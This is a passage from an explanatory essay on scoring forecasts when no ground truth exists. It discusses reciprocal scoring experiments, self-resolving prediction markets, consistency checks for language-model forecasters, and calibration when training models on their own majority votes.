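In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. They were randomly assigned to three groups, each with five $100 prizes. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's average is 0 and lower is better.

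| What decided the prizes | Error of central estimates | Error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A lottery (control group) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central estimates, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes and clearly better than the lottery. For full ranges, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03).

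This is weaker support for using the method on unanswerable questions than it appears, because the 17 superforecasters who supplied the target forecasts were competing for prizes based on actual outcomes. The reciprocal group was therefore matching people who had a direct incentive to be right, which nobody would have on an unanswerable question.

The full-range measure also can't show whether people were calibrated. It sums the squared distances between the outcome and each of five points in a forecaster's range. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as the 5th to 95th percentiles of a temperature that turns out to be 75. The forecaster scores 1,125, but someone who gave 80 degrees for all five points would have scored only 125. The measure isn't a proper scoring rule, because it rewards people for making their ranges too narrow.

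In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research partly supported the ranking. As the forecasters had predicted, it found that contact tracing and bans on gatherings of more than 50 people did relatively little, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated as the best single policy.

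Nobody can check these policy effects directly, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy. For 2021, their median forecast was about 110,000, and they typically gave a 5% chance that deaths would exceed 300,000. Nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. One miss is weak evidence of miscalibration, but it shows how the method can fail. Forecasters lost money only for differing from the other team, so they lost no money for an underestimate that both teams shared.

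Some forecasters also adjusted their answers to fit the other team. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Four respondents said one reason was that they expected the other team to be biased.

### Markets that settle on their last forecast

A market can solve part of this problem by comparing each forecaster with someone who knows more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose one in which people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and then give their own. After each forecast, a random draw determines whether the market closes. The last forecast then takes the place of the answer. If someone changes the market's probability from a to b, and the last forecast is r, they receive

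r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

For example, moving the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the last forecast is 80%, and loses 0.09 if it is 50%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because too few people came after them for a fair comparison. Nobody knows in advance whether they will be in this group.

Forecasters have some reason to exaggerate, because payments are larger when the last forecast is close to 0% or 100%, and an exaggerated forecast can push later ones in that direction. This influence weakens as later forecasters bring more new evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy if enough others forecast later and everyone else is honest. They assume that all forecasters start from the same beliefs and reason perfectly, and that each one's evidence is independent of the others' given the true answer.

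The number of people needed can be large. Suppose each person has one piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time. With about 45 later forecasters, their formula guarantees that a false report can shift the expected last forecast by at most one percentage point. Fewer may be enough, because the formula gives only an upper limit. If each of the 45 did five hours of research, the total would be 225 hours, so for a claim like Romney's, paying one fact-checker would be much cheaper.

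The assumption of independent evidence rules out most shared errors. Suppose ten forecasters each read a different news report, but all ten reports copied one article, and articles like it are right 70% of the time. Someone who knew this would predict 70%. If the forecasters treat the reports as independent, the odds rise from even to (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, and the market closes at 99.98%. Everyone who raised the price makes money, although such claims are true only 70% of the time.

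People could also just repeat the first forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely because people are paid for improving on the forecast before theirs, so repeating it earns nothing. They left experiments to future work.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) questions the simpler idea of settling an ordinary prediction market on its own final price, comparing such a market to a bubble with no underlying value. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so the market's success is not evidence that it would have worked without that expectation.

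### Checking whether probabilities fit together

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. They test whether related probabilities fit together, as Kato did to prove that some predictors were miscalibrated. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score violations by treating the probabilities as prices. The score is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. For a claim with probability p whose negation gets q, this is

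−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The score is zero if p and q add up to 100%. It is 0.010 for 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for 89% and 1%. Both sums are ten points away from 100%, but an error near 0% or 100% gives the trader a larger profit.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They gave language models from 2024 questions whose answers the researchers knew but the models couldn't have seen in training. A positive correlation in this table means that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores.

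| Check | Requirement | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional | A, times B given A, equals A and B together | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

With a different measure of inconsistency, the correlations for all ten checks were 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional check did best, but the highest of so many correlations is likely to be partly luck. Stronger models also tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures in the table. The study compared consistency only with overall Brier scores, so it is unclear how well consistency tracks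 calibration.

Paleka and colleagues adjusted the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to better satisfy certain consistency checks, but this didn't reliably improve the model's accuracy or its performance on other checks. A model can even pass the negation and rewording checks by answering 50% to every question, although it would fail the conditional check, because 50% times 50% is 25%.

A forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be badly calibrated. Suppose someone forecasts Chicago's weather using records from Phoenix, where it rains on 10% of days, is windy on 20%, and does both on 4%. The forecaster therefore gives a 10% chance of rain, a 40% chance of wind if it rains, and a 26% chance of rain or wind. These forecasts are consistent because they all come from the same set of real days, but if it rains in Chicago on 35% of days, the 10% forecast is far too low. Finding the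 error would require comparing the forecasts with Chicago's actual weather, and a few weeks of it would be enough.

### Training language models on their own agreement

Developers also use agreement to train language models without labels. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This often makes models more accurate, even though the most common answer can be wrong.

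*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation based on how training combines many questions. In its experiments on mathematics, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. Wrong labels mostly cancel out if their errors are unrelated. Randomly reversing 30% of the correct labels reduced the training signal to 40% of its strength on average but left its direction intact. Reversing the same share by a fixed rule based on answer length destroyed that direction. Wilson and colleagues therefore expect training on agreement to fail where a model's errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception.

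Calibration depends on how the training uses the votes. Suppose 20 of a model's 32 answers to a question agree. Training could treat the majority answer as correct and reward the model for being 100% confident in it, or it could reward a confidence of 20/32 (about 63%). *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. The table shows the results for one small model, Qwen3-8B.

| Questions | Answers right after vote-share training | Calibration error before training | After treating the majority as correct | After using the vote share |
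|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (school mathematics contest) | 81% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest) | 31% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 15% | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | 15% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Treating the majority answer as correct left the model extremely overconfident on factual questions. Using the vote share instead helped a great deal, and it did more than lower all the probabilities. On HotpotQA, discrimination rose from 0.60 to 0.80, where random guessing gets 0.5, but the stated probabilities were still off by 33 percentage points on average.

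The method also partly repaired calibration that hadn't carried over to new questions. Zhang and colleagues first trained the same model on mathematics with Damani and colleagues' reward for correctness and calibration. The model's calibration error on Natural Questions was then 0.73, and training on vote shares, without any labels, reduced it to 0.29.

Labels still worked better where they were available. Across four mathematics tests, the average calibration error was 0.14 with vote shares and 0.07 for a model trained with the true answers. The second figure makes labels look better than they are, because that model had trained on the answers to the test questions.

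Zhang and colleagues proved that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most 2ε, where ε is the average gap between an answer's vote share and its true chance of being correct. The bound is reassuring only if ε is small, and measuring ε requires labels. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 28 of 32 attempts, the method trains it to state about 88% confidence in that answer.

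Collecting more votes doesn't help with such errors. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that voting quickly removes random variation but not systematic bias. If a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote among 101 attempts will be wrong about 98% of the time.

Training can also make a shared error worse. Rewarding the majority answer raises its vote share, and therefore the confidence that the model learns to state. In the worst case, every attempt gives the same wrong answer with nearly 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by basing the targets mainly on the model's votes from before training and updating them slowly. *RESTRAIN* (2025) describes another safeguard, which penalizes all of a model's answers to a question when too few of them agree.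 This discourages learning from weak majorities but doesn't help when nearly every attempt gives the same wrong answer.

### Testing the methods on questions that settle

Supporters can reply that researchers can test these methods on questions that do have answers. Researchers did this in the reciprocal scoring experiment and in the comparison of consistency with Brier scores. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the truth serum mainly by asking people whether they recognized things. Researchers can catch false claims of recognition by including things that don't exist.

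Such tests can show that a method fails even under good conditions. But trusting a method that passes means assuming it will work equally well on questions that are never resolved. People make the same kind of assumption when they rely on trivia or short-term forecasts.

Suppose researchers test reciprocal scoring, which scores people by how closely they match a panel of forecasters, on 200 questions about the next month. Events the panel rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and people who match the panel closely turn out to be well calibrated too. The researchers then use the same panel for questions about 2100, where only half of the events it rates 80% likely will happen. People who match the panel just as closely will get equally good scores, but they will be overconfident by 30 percentage points on those events. The 200 settled questions couldn't have revealed this, because the panel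 had learned from years of feedback on similar short-term questions but had no feedback on events so far away.

People may also behave differently when they know no answer will ever come. The traders in the replication market and the superforecasters in the reciprocal scoring experiment both expected their rewards to depend on actual outcomes. Without that expectation, they might have put in less effort or tried harder to guess what others would say.

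Researchers can at least test whether a method still works over longer periods. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that will resolve by the end of 2028. Once the questions resolve, researchers can check whether the models that were more consistent in 2024 were also more accurate about events up to four years away. The original comparison covered only a few months. Using the same checks for forecasts about 2100 would still require assuming that the relationship holds for another seven decades.
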